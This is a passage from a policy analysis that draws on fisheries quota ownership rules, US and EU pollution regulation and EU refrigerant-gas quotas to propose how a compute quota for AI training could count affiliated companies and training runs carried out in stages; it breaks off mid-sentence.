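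New England's groundfish fishery covers cod, haddock, flounders and other fish that live near the sea floor. Most fishing takes place through sectors, which are groups of permit holders who pool their allowances. Each permit carries a percentage of each stock, which the holder adds to the pool on joining.

NMFS limited these holdings in 2017 under a measure called Amendment 18. The Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2017) bars anyone from holding more than 5% of the permits, or an average of more than 15.5% across the 15 stocks. At the time, 5% came to 67 permits, and the largest holder had 50. An average of 15.5% across 15 stocks adds up to 232.5 percentage points, and the largest holder had 141.

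The limits therefore restricted nobody, since the largest holder of permits could still buy a third more and the largest holder of shares could increase its holdings by about 65%. Compass Lexecon had recommended that no owner hold more than 15.5% of any single stock. The council made 15.5% an average across stocks instead, so an owner could hold 30% of one stock by holding less of others. NMFS expected that in most stocks nobody could acquire more than about 20%. Conservation groups and the Massachusetts fisheries agency objected that the limits would encourage more consolidation, and NMFS acknowledged that more was likely.

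By contrast, the counting rule is strict. NMFS treats any part-owner as a full owner, with no minimum stake, so a 2% partner in a boat counts as owning the whole permit. Anyone applying for or renewing a permit must name everyone with an ownership interest.

NMFS also closed a gap before anyone could use it. An owner may buy a permit that takes its holdings over the share limit, but must "shelve" at least one permit the following year. Nobody can fish or lease a shelved permit, although the owner can sell it. NMFS noticed that the owner could sell it to a relative, which would let a family control more than the limit. The final rule requires any such sale to be at arm's length, to an independent buyer, with the owner keeping no interest in the permit or control over it.

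The rules for sectors address a similar concern. According to the Federal Register (2026), a sector needs permits held by at least three people with no common ownership interest, so one owner can't form a sector from three of its own companies.

Carlos Rafael, the best-known offender in this fishery, misreported his catch, a crime that had little to do with his holding permits through many companies. Rafael owned a large fleet in New Bedford, Massachusetts, and pleaded guilty in 2017. Federal prosecutors said he had misreported more than 780,000 pounds of fish, for example by recording cod, for which quota was scarce, as haddock, for which it was plentiful. Regulators normally compare a boat's report with the buyer's, but Rafael also owned the business that bought fish from his boats, so both reports came from him. He was exposed by undercover agents who pretended they wanted to buy his business.

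A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, and a 2019 civil settlement made him sell his permits and leave the industry. Perfect information about who owned his companies would not have revealed the false reports, so his case is evidence about measurement and only weak evidence about whether the ownership rules worked.

### Iceland: a control test that officials stopped using

Iceland is the clearest case of owners getting round a limit. One company or group of "related parties" may hold at most 12% of the cod quota, 20% of haddock, herring and several other species, 35% of redfish, and 12% of the total value of all quotas. *Eftirlit Fiskistofu* (2018), a report by the national audit office, Ríkisendurskoðun, examined how the Directorate of Fisheries enforced these limits.

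Two companies count as related if one holds a majority of the other's shares or votes, directly or indirectly, or has "real control" of it by any other means. Subsidiaries' holdings count towards the majority, so if a parent owns 30% of a fishing company and two of its subsidiaries own 15% each, the parent has 60%. Companies are also related if the same owners, each with at least 10%, together hold a majority of each company. For this test, the law adds the stakes of a person's spouse, parents and children to the person's own, but not those of brothers and sisters.

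This rule is strong on paper because it combines a majority test with a control test, but control was hard to prove. In 2009 and 2010 the Directorate investigated whether the fishing companies Samherji, Síldarvinnslan and Gjögur were related. The companies replied that there was no basis for saying that Samherji and Gjögur really controlled Síldarvinnslan. In 2011 the Directorate's lawyer wrote to the ministry that even strong signs had not been enough to prove control when companies denied it. These signs included a large stake below 50%, close cooperation, and the same person in a key position at two companies.

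Officials then largely gave up on the test. According to a ministry memorandum, the Directorate said at a meeting in December 2015 that it no longer followed its own procedures for it, and its lawyers had concluded some years earlier that the provision was unworkable. The Directorate later told the auditors that this overstated its view, though it agreed that control was hard to prove.

The only remaining check was a routine one, twice a year, that took about two working days in total. Staff listed each company's holdings by its registration number and published the top 100. They did not systematically combine the holdings of related companies, and relied almost entirely on owners to report their links to other companies. Between 2009 and 2017 the Directorate opened three larger inquiries into connections between companies.

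HB Grandi was the only company in the main quota system to exceed a limit between 2013 and 2017, and it did so twice, by less than 0.5%. But checking one company at a time can't find a group that has divided its quota among several. In 2010, the head of the Directorate told a government working group that owners over the limit had moved quota away, in some cases to companies that were related in fact but not in law. They had time to do this because the law gives an owner over the limit six months to get below it before losing the excess.

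In 2011 the Directorate proposed that the law list the kinds of cooperation that count, and that companies cooperating in those ways have to prove they were not acting together. Icelandic securities and banking law offered models. Bills in 2011 and 2013 to widen the definition both failed. The government tried again in the 2020–21 session with Alþingi's *Frumvarp til laga um breytingu á ýmsum lögum á sviði fiskveiðistjórnunar*, a bill on penalties and related parties.

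A further bill in 2025 would have adopted competition law's definition of control from 2027 and added a rule for minority stakes. If one fishing company owned 20% or more of another, part of the second company's quota would count towards the first company's limit, even without control. Samkeppniseftirlitið, the competition regulator, supported both changes. It pointed out that it and the Directorate could reach opposite conclusions about the same two companies because they used different tests. But it opposed a clause that would have punished only serious or repeated breaches committed on purpose, since officials find intent difficult to prove. It wanted fines of up to 10% of turnover.

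Minority holdings were still escaping the rules in 2026. A study for the ministry found that the 20 largest fishing groups held stakes worth 228 billion krónur in other fishing companies at the end of 2024. Másson (2026) reported in *„Einhvers konar toppur á ísjakanum“*, for the news site Vísir, that the study did not treat Brim and Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur as related. Guðmundur Kristjánsson, Brim's chief executive, owns all of Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur and 49.5% of Brim (formerly HB Grandi). Nothing in Másson's report suggests that he chose 49.5% to stay below a majority, but the effect is the same either way.

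### Fishing another owner's quota

The easiest ways round a limit are legal. An owner can hold a modest share, lease other people's quota every year, and fish far more quota than the limit would let them own.

In New England the limits apply to permits and the shares attached to them, but not to the pounds of fish that a sector receives each year. A company can therefore catch far more than 15.5% of a stock if other members of its sector let it catch their part of the pool. The crab fisheries in Alaska have a similar gap. According to the text at Chan Robles, the limits don't cover quota used by a cooperative of crab fishers. When the crab quotas began in 2005, the number of boats in the Bristol Bay red king crab fishery fell from about 250 to about 90 in one season, largely because owners pooled or leased their quota and left their boats in port. Many of them still owned quota, so a count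 of owners would have missed most of the change.

The same has happened in crab processing, where a few plants can now handle most of the crab without holding most of the quota. Plants need quota to buy part of the catch, with a limit of 30% of that quota per company, except for initial allocations. But a plant can also process crab for another company for a fee. In 2024 NMFS widened the exemptions for this work and removed the limit on how much a single facility could process, according to the Federal Register.

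NMFS has also relaxed a rule on the basis of company links. Some halibut and sablefish owners may hire a skipper to fish their quota instead of going to sea themselves, provided they own the vessel. Under a change published in the Federal Register (2002), an indirect interest in the vessel through a company is enough. Owners have reason to declare a link that benefits them, but to deny one that would lead the agency to add their quotas together. A compute regulator could therefore encourage developers to declare affiliates by offering some advantage in return, such as permission to move unused quota within a group.

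Regulators have fairly good reasons to tolerate leasing. A lease lets a small owner keep the quota while an efficient boat catches the fish, and the owner can take it back the next year. Leasing also leaves a record. In Iceland, a transfer of one year's quota takes effect only after the Directorate confirms it, and the notice gives the amount and, unless both ships belong to the same owner, the price.

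### Which tests carry over to compute

Ownership tests carry over well from fishing quotas to compute quotas, because a share register works the same way for a trawler company and an AI laboratory. The fisheries differ most in how they treat a part-owner. The table shows how many units would count against an owner with a 5%, 40% or 60% stake in a company that held 100 units of quota.

| Rule | 5% stake | 40% stake | 60% stake |
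|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, proportional | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Alaska, 10-percent rule | 0, unless the owner has control | 100 | 100 |
| New England | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Iceland, law as audited in 2018 | 0, unless officials prove control | 0, unless officials prove control | 100 |
| Iceland, 2025 bill | 0, unless the owner has control | A part | 100 |

The New England rule would harm AI companies even more than the low ownership threshold discussed in the last section, because they have passive investors. Counting in proportion to ownership suits passive investments and avoids a sudden change at 49%, but it would still need a control test for an owner who runs a company with 40% of the shares.

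Iceland's law had both the control test and the reports of every stake of 10% or more that the last section favoured, but enforcement was weak. The Directorate received ownership reports only when something changed, had to prove control against the companies' denials, and put very little staff time into the work. A compute regulator would have an easier job, with a few dozen licensees compared with more than 1,200 vessels with quota licences in Iceland. It should still collect owner lists every year, as Alaska does for crab, and put the burden of proof on companies that share managers, money or unpublished models.

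New England's arm's-length rule also transfers to compute quotas. If a licensee has to give up a licence or a spare quota, the buyer should be independent, and the licensee should keep no right to the models the buyer trains with it. This would make it harder for the licensee to use a spin-out as a second quota.

The closest equivalent to Alaska's boat limit is a limit on a single training run. Both cap the total quota used on one boat or in one run, whoever owns that quota. However, a boat is much easier to identify than a run, which a developer can stop and resume under another name.

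A fisheries regulator concerned with who owns the industry can let one company fish another's quota, because the ownership doesn't change. But leasing compute quota would let developers pool their allowances to train one large model while a register of quota owners still listed equal holdings. A rule on joint runs, like the one in the last section, would have to cover leased quota too.

Missing an affiliate also does more harm under a flat compute quota than under a fishing quota. Fishing shares add up to 100% of the permitted catch, so an owner who hides two companies behind relatives takes fish from other owners without raising the total, whereas an extra compute licence raises the total amount of compute allowed. The harm would be closer to that in fishing if the law fixed an industry total and divided it into shares.

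The largest difference between fishing quotas and compute quotas is in measurement. A boat has to bring its fish to a harbour, where someone can weigh them, and nobody can land the same fish twice, whereas computation leaves only records behind.

But weighing fish can be unreliable. Ríkisendurskoðun found that between 2013 and 2017 Icelandic inspectors watched licensed companies weigh, on average, less than half a percent of the landed catch. Companies deduct the weight of the ice packed with the fish, so declaring more ice reduces the catch counted against the quota. The Directorate therefore compares the percentage of ice a company declares with and without an inspector watching. It publishes the differences, and if they are large, it may watch all of the company's weighing for up to six weeks.

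A compute auditor could use this test too. Developers will have to report how much of their chips' work was training and how much was serving customers, and an auditor could compare the split during an unannounced visit with the split in the months before. The comparison would only work if the developer could not easily change its workload for the visit. A developer that owns its data centres would also supply both the training log and the record of chip use, just as Rafael supplied both the boat's report and the buyer's. The auditor would therefore need to get electricity bills or chip readings from somebody else.

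A compute regulator has one advantage over a fisheries regulator. An owner who splits fishing quota among three companies can keep them separate indefinitely and collect the profits, but a developer who splits one large run among companies still has to join the pieces. That involves engineers, storage and network traffic in each company, any of which can give an investigator evidence of a connection that does not appear in the share registers.

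## How emissions rules treat split plants and newly created quota holders

Pollution regulators have faced two kinds of splitting that a compute regulator should expect. An owner can divide a plant, or an upgrade to a plant, so that each part stays below the size at which strict rules begin. Where a government gives free quota to newcomers, one owner can also register several companies as newcomers. American air-pollution law has long dealt with divided plants, and the European Union's quotas for refrigerant gases made it profitable to create companies.

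### When several facilities count as one source

The US Clean Air Act puts heavier duties on "major" sources of pollution. For operating permits, a plant usually counts as major if it could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year at full capacity. The owner of a plant that could emit 180 tons could therefore avoid those duties if regulators treated it as two plants of 90 tons each.

Regulators treat facilities as a single source if they share an industrial classification code, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control, as Horder (2012) explains in *Scope of the Single Source Doctrine*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compares only the first two digits of the code, so a paint factory and a plastics factory both count as chemical plants. Officials don't have to prove that the owner wanted to avoid a permit.

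The word "adjacent" caused the most trouble. EPA used to treat distant sites as adjacent if they worked together as one operation, and it applied this reading to Summit Petroleum, which owned gas wells and the plant that removed sulphur compounds from their gas. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, according to Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), so whether it was a major source depended on whether the wells and their flares were counted with it. The wells lay between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit didn't own the land in between, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of "Adjacent"*.

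EPA argued that Summit's sites were "truly interrelated", a phrase Judge Suhrheinrich quotes in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA*. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. It held that "adjacent" has its ordinary meaning, which concerns distance, and told EPA to decide again on that basis. Summit probably didn't scatter its wells to avoid a permit, since companies drill where the gas is, but the ruling would help an owner who did spread out a plant for that reason.

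EPA at first kept its old reading outside the four states of the Sixth Circuit, until another appeals court stopped it in 2014. In 2016 the agency wrote a rule for oil and gas that treats separate sites as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. In 2019 it issued guidance telling regulators to judge adjacency in all other industries by physical proximity alone.

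A compute regulator should not copy the adjacency requirement, because a developer that trained one model across distant sites would get a separate allowance at each. EPA's functional test, which a court rejected, suits computation much better because the regulator cares whether the sites are producing the same model. EPA lost because its regulation said "adjacent" and the agency read it to mean "connected". A legislature can avoid this problem by writing the functional test into the quota law.

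### How EPA narrowed common control

EPA once interpreted common control broadly as well. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, a contract could be enough to link two facilities with no common owner, for instance if one had to buy everything the other produced.

Rotting waste in a landfill gives off gas, and a separate company often builds a plant next door to turn the gas into fuel or electricity. Because the plant can't run without the landfill, officials could treat the two as one source even if the companies dealt with each other at arm's length.

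Meadowbrook Energy, which had such an arrangement with the Keystone landfill in Pennsylvania, objected. EPA (2018) agreed in a letter to the state's regulator that the state could treat the two facilities as separate. It redefined control as the power of one company to "dictate decisions of the other" that could affect whether air rules apply or whether the facility complies with them. National Law Review explains that the power to influence those decisions is not enough. EPA wanted to avoid holding a company responsible for decisions it had no authority to make.

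NACAA (2019), the association of state and local clean air agencies, warned that the new reading might give companies a reason to structure their owner and operator arrangements to avoid review. It did not report that any company had done so. The new reading also left some earlier decisions standing. When the owner of a landfill in Ocean County, New Jersey, asked EPA to reverse a 2009 finding that the landfill and a gas-to-energy plant were one source, EPA (2019) replied that it would weigh the facts differently today but still considered the finding reasonable.

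For AI, the older reading would link a licensee with a contractor that sells all its synthetic training data to that licensee. The 2018 reading would link them only if the licensee can dictate how the contractor uses its chips. This is fairer to small suppliers, which may depend on one large customer without being controlled by it. But the regulator has to read the contract to apply the 2018 reading, and a developer can leave its instructions out. Counting compute against the quota of the developer it is used for, as under BIS's "to or for" wording, avoids the question of control.

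### Projects that belong together

The owner of an existing major plant needs another permit, usually with modern pollution controls, before making a change that raises emissions significantly. For nitrogen oxides, "significantly" means at least 40 tons a year. An owner planning an upgrade that adds 60 tons a year therefore has a reason to describe it as two projects that add 30 tons each.

EPA (2009) told owners and permitting authorities to combine the emissions of activities that are "substantially related", meaning they depend on each other technically or economically. If a new burner can't reach its planned output without a larger fan, the burner and the fan are one project even if the owner applies for them separately.

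EPA also limited how far officials could go in combining projects. According to an EPA fact sheet (2018), officials need not group changes because of timing alone, or simply because they all serve the plant's basic purpose. Officials presume that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, although the facts of a case can overturn this presumption.

These principles had no effect for almost ten years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned against them, and EPA suspended them indefinitely, as Vorys' *USEPA Concludes Reconsideration of 2009 NSR Project Aggregation Interpretation* (2018) recounts. In 2010 the agency proposed to revoke them. In November 2018 it lifted the suspension and kept the 2009 interpretation (EPA, 2018). The text of the regulation did not change, so the definition of a single project depended on which officials were interpreting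 it.

The permit rules also add up a plant's emissions increases and reductions over roughly five years, but officials do this only after a project is significant by itself. A series of small, unrelated projects therefore never triggers the wider count. A running total for compute should apply without that condition.

Since 2020, EPA has also let owners subtract a project's emissions reductions when they determine whether the project is significant. Environmental groups petitioned against the change, which gives owners a reason to draw a project's boundary widely when it includes reductions and narrowly when it doesn't. This is less of a concern for compute quotas, because no stage of training lowers the FLOP total.

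### Adding up boilers in the European Union

The EU Emissions Trading System requires industrial plants to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It covers sites that burn fuel with a total rated thermal input (the rate at which their equipment can take in energy from fuel) above 20 megawatts (MW). Officials add together the site's boilers, turbines, furnaces and other combustion units, so an owner who replaces one 22.5 MW boiler with five of 4.5 MW is still over the limit.

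The official capacity total leaves out units below 3 MW, so a site with eight 2.9 MW boilers has 23.2 MW of capacity but an official total of zero. If larger units on the same site take the total over 20 MW, the permit covers the small ones too.

The exemption spares officials from listing every small heater, and few owners would rebuild a boiler house in pieces to exploit it. The same exemption for compute would be more dangerous. The 3 MW threshold is 15% of the 20 MW limit, and 15% of the 29,000-chip limit in earlier examples is 4,350 chips. A developer with 22 clusters of 4,000 chips would hold 88,000 chips, enough for 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and its official total would also be zero. Training one model over so many sites is hard, but the developer might only need a few of the clusters to go uncounted. A regulator could excuse small clusters from detailed reports and still count their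 capacity toward the total.

The European sum also covers only one installation. It doesn't combine a company's plants in different towns, so it doesn't help with affiliates or distant sites.

### How many firms stay under a threshold

Livestock farms provide some of the best evidence of how owners respond to size limits. In 2003, American water pollution rules became stricter for the largest farms, with a threshold of 2,500 animals for hogs. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) examines whether farms changed their size to stay under the threshold.

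The study used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off where one would otherwise expect a smooth curve. Without the rules, about as many farms should have slightly fewer than 2,500 hogs as slightly more. The distribution of farm sizes was smooth at that point before 2003, but by 2007 it had a sharp break, with farms crowded just below 2,500 hogs.

They estimated that 8% of the potentially regulated farms near the threshold had avoided regulation in this way, and up to 23% in some states. Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the threshold, not from existing farms that shrank. Planning a small farm is cheaper than shrinking a large one, and the same is likely true of training runs. A regulator who announces a quota long before it takes effect gives developers time to structure their companies and runs to avoid it.

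Size figures alone don't show whether the owner of a farm with 2,400 hogs has another 2,400 down the road. Federal rules count two farms under common ownership as one if they adjoin or share a waste disposal system. The shared-waste condition is a functional test like the one EPA wanted for gas wells, but an owner who builds a second farm a mile away with its own waste lagoon legally has two farms.

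Size limits still had some effect despite avoidance at the margin. In *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024) linked the regulatory records of Iowa farms to river pollution monitors below them. They found that the rules for the largest hog farms cut ammonia downstream of those farms by 6 to 9%.

A compute quota would probably provoke more avoidance than the hog rules, which only added permits and paperwork. The statistical method needs a large sample, so a regulator with thirty licensees couldn't draw a meaningful curve of their sizes, but after a few years it might have several hundred reported training runs to plot. A cluster of runs at 9.9×10^25 FLOP would not prove that anyone had broken a 10^26 limit, but an auditor could use it to choose which runs to check first.

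### Free quota for new importers

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and many are thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide as greenhouse gases. Since 2015 the EU has limited the amount companies may produce or import for its market. Each company needs a quota for its share of the limit, which is measured in tonnes of CO2 equivalent and falls every few years.

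The European Commission at first gave HFC quotas away. Most went to companies in proportion to their sales in 2009–2012, but the Commission kept a reserve for other companies so that newcomers could enter the market. To claim from the reserve, a company only had to declare that it intended to sell HFCs.

If the regulator divides a reserve of R tonnes equally among the companies that apply, an owner with k companies, competing with D other applicants, receives

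R × k / (D + k).

Suppose 1,000 applicants share a reserve of 4 million tonnes equally, so each receives 4,000 tonnes. If one of them registers nine more companies and they all apply, there are 1,009 applicants and the owner of the ten companies receives about 39,600 tonnes. At €10 a tonne, the price the environmental group ECOS uses in its calculations, the owner's quota rises in value from €40,000 to about €396,000, a gain far larger than the cost of nine letterbox companies.

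ECOS's *Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation* (2020) complained that thousands of companies had gained valuable quotas in this way and could sell them for profit. It estimated that free allocation to old and new companies together had cost the EU budget over €8 billion in six years. It also reported that shell companies were importing gas under an exemption for anyone selling less than 100 tonnes a year. An owner could multiply that exemption by registering more companies, without claiming any quota. ECOS was campaigning for quotas to be auctioned or sold for a fee, and its "thousands" may count the same company once for each year it claimed. Still, the Commission's decision on quotas for 2021 listed 1,386 companies, according to the trade news site Refindustry.

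New entrants could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. The Commission recalculates companies' shares, including those of companies that started with none, from their recent sales at least every three years. An owner whose ten companies had used their free quota would then have ten sales records and a claim on the main part of the quota.

#### The beneficial-owner rule of 2019

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* (2019) describes owners who register several companies to receive more quota than one company would. The regulation treats all companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant. The company that registered first receives the quota unless the owner names another. After two rounds of applications, the Commission cancels the extra registrations. It also treats the companies as one when it recalculates shares,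 so the owner can't build up a separate record for each.

Under the regulation, officials could check a company's claim of separate ownership by asking for its financial statements, a business plan, proof of its management structure, and details of any "legal, economic or fiscal links" with other registered companies. The company had ten working days to reply and could lose its registration if it supplied false information.

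The regulation takes its definition of a beneficial owner from the EU's anti-money-laundering law, which treats a stake above 25% as a sign of ownership. Four partners with exactly a quarter each would fall just short, though officials could still ask who controls the company. The regulation does not mention relatives, whereas Iceland's fishing law adds their stakes together.

It is hard to say how well the rule worked. EFCTC, which represents European producers of these gases, praised the Commission for applying it rigorously. The 1,386 companies in the 2021 decision held quotas after the rule took effect, but some would have been ordinary importers and others newcomers who had since earned their own share. EFCTC had earlier complained that officials didn't check newcomers well enough, and that a company that imported too much could shut down to escape the consequences, according to Cooling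 Post. It also estimated that illegal imports amounted to as much as a third of the legal quota, though its members lose sales to illegal importers, which gave it a reason to put the figure high. Rules about company ownership don't stop smugglers, who import without a quota. The European Commission's own *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) found "an urgent need to improve implementation and enforcement".

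#### Tighter entry since 2024

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) kept the beneficial-owner rule and moved it into the main law. A company claiming from the reserve now needs three consecutive years of experience in trading chemicals or servicing cooling or fire-protection equipment. Every company must now give a physical address where it does business, and only one company may register at each address. Companies must also now pay €3 for each tonne of quota. The exemption for sales below 100 tonnes no longer appears in the list of exceptions.

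According to the preamble, the charge is meant partly to stop the market from fragmenting further. On its own, it would do so only to some extent. In the example, the owner of ten companies would pay about €119,000 for quota worth €396,000, a profit of some €277,000. The charge helps most when the market price of quota is near €3, but that price should rise because the limit on total sales falls from 42.9 million tonnes a year in 2025–26 to 21.7 million in 2027–29. Unless the EU raises the charge or auctions the quota, it will therefore have to rely mainly on the ownership and experience tests to keep out invented companies.

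The three-year test is probably the strongest of the new conditions, since a newly registered company cannot pass it. However, an owner can buy an old company, and a real newcomer from outside the trade has to wait. The address rule is crude but easy to enforce, because an official can find two companies at one address without knowing anything about their shareholders.

### How the United States reserved quota for newcomers

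The United States started its HFC programme later, under a 2020 law. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) set up yearly allowances, most of which went to existing producers and importers. EPA set some aside for newcomers, and could learn from Europe's experience.

The ownership test for this set-aside is very broad. EPA's *Set-aside of application-specific allowances, production allowances, and consumption allowances* excludes subsidiaries and any company with a common ownership stake in the relevant group, and it also covers some past corporate affiliations. Newcomers had to disclose all their owners and each one's percentage stake when they applied. If total requests exceeded the set-aside, EPA reduced allocations proportionally.

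| | EU reserve, under the 2024 regulation | US set-aside |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €3 per tonne of CO2 equivalent | Free |
| Linked companies | Those with the same beneficial owner share one quota | A company with any common ownership stake is shut out |
| Resale by a newcomer | Only after it has earned a share based on past sales, and only once | Barred |
| Applications | By June 2024, by April 2027, then at least every three years | One round, with allowances issued in March 2022 |

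The American ban on resale removes the profit from creating a company just to sell its quota, and the single application round left owners little time to create new companies. Companies that entered in March 2022 were still receiving allowances for 2025, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*. Companies that wanted to enter after the application round had to buy allowances from someone else.

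A test based on "any common ownership stake" would do even more damage as a general rule for AI companies than the low ownership thresholds discussed earlier. It does less harm in a set-aside, because a company that fails it misses out on a free allocation but keeps whatever it had before. A compute regulator could use a strict test to decide who may receive a new licence, and the control test favoured earlier to decide whose quota a company's training counts against.

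### Training stages as related projects

The "substantially related" test fits a training run carried out in stages. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and then continues from the checkpoint with another 10^26, the second stage could not exist without the first. EPA officials have to infer such dependence from engineering plans and budgets, while a compute auditor can ask which weights a stage started from.

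EPA does not combine projects merely because they serve the plant's basic purpose, and this principle also applies to compute limits. All of a laboratory's models serve its business, but under a limit on single runs, two models trained separately from scratch should still count as two runs. The distinction rarely matters under a yearly quota, which counts the laboratory's total compute.

The three-year presumption needs more care. Few AI developers would leave a partly trained model unused for three years to obtain a fresh allowance, because competitors would overtake it by then. But if a regulator shortened the period to three months because AI moves faster than boiler upgrades, waiting might be worth it. A compute count that follows the weights needs no time limit, since the weights still reflect the earlier training however long the developer waits.

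### New licences as free quota

Giving free emissions quota to new entrants resembles giving each new AI licensee 10^26 FLOP. But the EU divided a fixed reserve among new entrants, so an owner with ten companies took quota from other applicants without raising the total. Under a flat per-company compute quota, ten new companies would add 10^27 FLOP of training.

A regulator could close this gap by setting aside a fixed amount of compute for all new licensees. Suppose the reserve is 5×10^26 FLOP and ten independent companies apply, so each receives 5×10^25. If one owner secretly registers two more companies, the twelve applicants receive about 4.2×10^25 each, and the owner's three companies hold 1.25×10^26 between them. The total is still 5×10^26, but the other nine companies have each lost about a sixth of their quota, which gives them a strong reason to tell the regulator what they know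 about the owner. However, if many companies apply, honest applicants might each receive too little to train a useful model.

Some of the EU's conditions on entry would suit compute quotas better than others. Requiring three years of trading would keep out shell companies, but also most real AI start-ups. The 2019 regulation's requests for accounts, business plans and links to other companies are a better model, and a compute regulator could also ask for the applicant's chip contracts and a list of its research staff. The one-company-per-address rule would not work, because unrelated developers rent space in the same data centres.

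The regulator should copy the American bar on resale in full. Otherwise it would be worth creating new licensees just to lease their quotas to established laboratories. The regulator should also avoid basing future quotas on past use, or at least combine the records of affiliated companies as the EU does, so that nobody can turn several new licences into several permanent ones.

Penalties need to work against a company that may not exist for long. The EU takes penalties into account when it calculates later quotas, which matters little to a company that has already finished its work and closed. A compute regulator could demand a deposit before a new licensee starts its first run, or a guarantee from its largest investors. A genuine start-up whose backers can pay for 10^26 FLOP should be able to provide both.

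## Counting a training run carried out in stages

A developer gains nothing by stopping a run and restarting it under another name if the regulator's count carries over with the weights. But the regulator must specify what to count, because the finished weights also depend on fine-tuning, generated data and experiments, which may be in different accounts. Existing rules and proposals differ on several of these items by enough to determine whether a developer has kept to its quota.

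### Why one model can have many accounts

During a long training run, developers regularly save the partly trained model to a file, called a checkpoint, so that a chip failure doesn't force them to repeat weeks of work. Another cluster, owned by the same company or a different one, can load that file and continue training from the same point, the next day or a year later.

Developers run the later stages as separate jobs even when they aren't trying to hide anything. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces behavior that scores well. Developers also use models to write training material, called synthetic data. Generating this data is inference, so it can look like ordinary customer use in a cloud provider's records.

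These stages vary greatly in how much compute they use. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in the stages after pre-training.

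Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to produce each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models don't train this way from start to finish.

### Four lawful jobs, one model over the limit

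Suppose the licensee in the running example has 29,000 H100s and trains its 3×10^26 FLOP model in four stages of 75 days. Each stage uses 0.75×10^26 FLOP.

| Stage | Limit of 10^26 on each job | Total behind the model | Limit of 10^26 on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-training up to a checkpoint | Within | 0.75×10^26 | Within |
| 2. Pre-training resumed | Within | 1.5×10^26 | Over |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Within | 2.25×10^26 | Over |
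| 4. Generating data and fine-tuning on it | Within | 3×10^26 | Over |

An official who checks each job separately finds that all four filings are lawful. If the limit applies to the model instead, the developer reaches it 25 days into the second stage.

### What European and Californian law adds together

The European Union has the most detailed official counting method. Its AI Act places extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute toward that threshold. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now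 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). So far the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The European Commission considers a model to begin when its large pre-training run starts. Anything the developer later does to it, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model, even after release. All four stages in the table would therefore count together. The Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer starts from, so calling the first stage an experiment before the "large" run would not exclude it.

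Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they reject, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out publicly available synthetic data, tests of the model, calculations repeated to save memory, and experiments that contributed only to staff knowledge. They may also leave out the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation, a gap discussed in the next section.

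A different test applies to an unconnected company that modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only its own changes. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model above the risk threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final version expressly limits the test to these outside companies, so the original developer can't use it to turn its own later stages into new models.

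A quota regulator should not copy the one-third test. Suppose a licensee trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and passes it down a chain of companies, each of which adds just under a third of what it received. After four companies the total is about 3.16×10^26 FLOP, and none has crossed the threshold. The Commission designed the test to decide who should document a changed model, and it expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

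A fixed amount is a little better. Pistillo and colleagues record that, under the final text of California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If each company in a chain stayed just under that amount of compute, it would take seven of them to get from 10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The list omits generating training data, so some of the compute used in the fourth stage might not count toward the threshold.

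The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as practice develops. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 text. The date looks more like a misprint than evidence of a new edition.

### Two proposals for what to count

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning counts because the model trains on its own attempts, but generating a stock of synthetic text does not, because the developer could train any other model on it. They acknowledge that the preamble of the AI Act instead lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

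Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more. They propose seven principles for laws that use compute or cost as a threshold:

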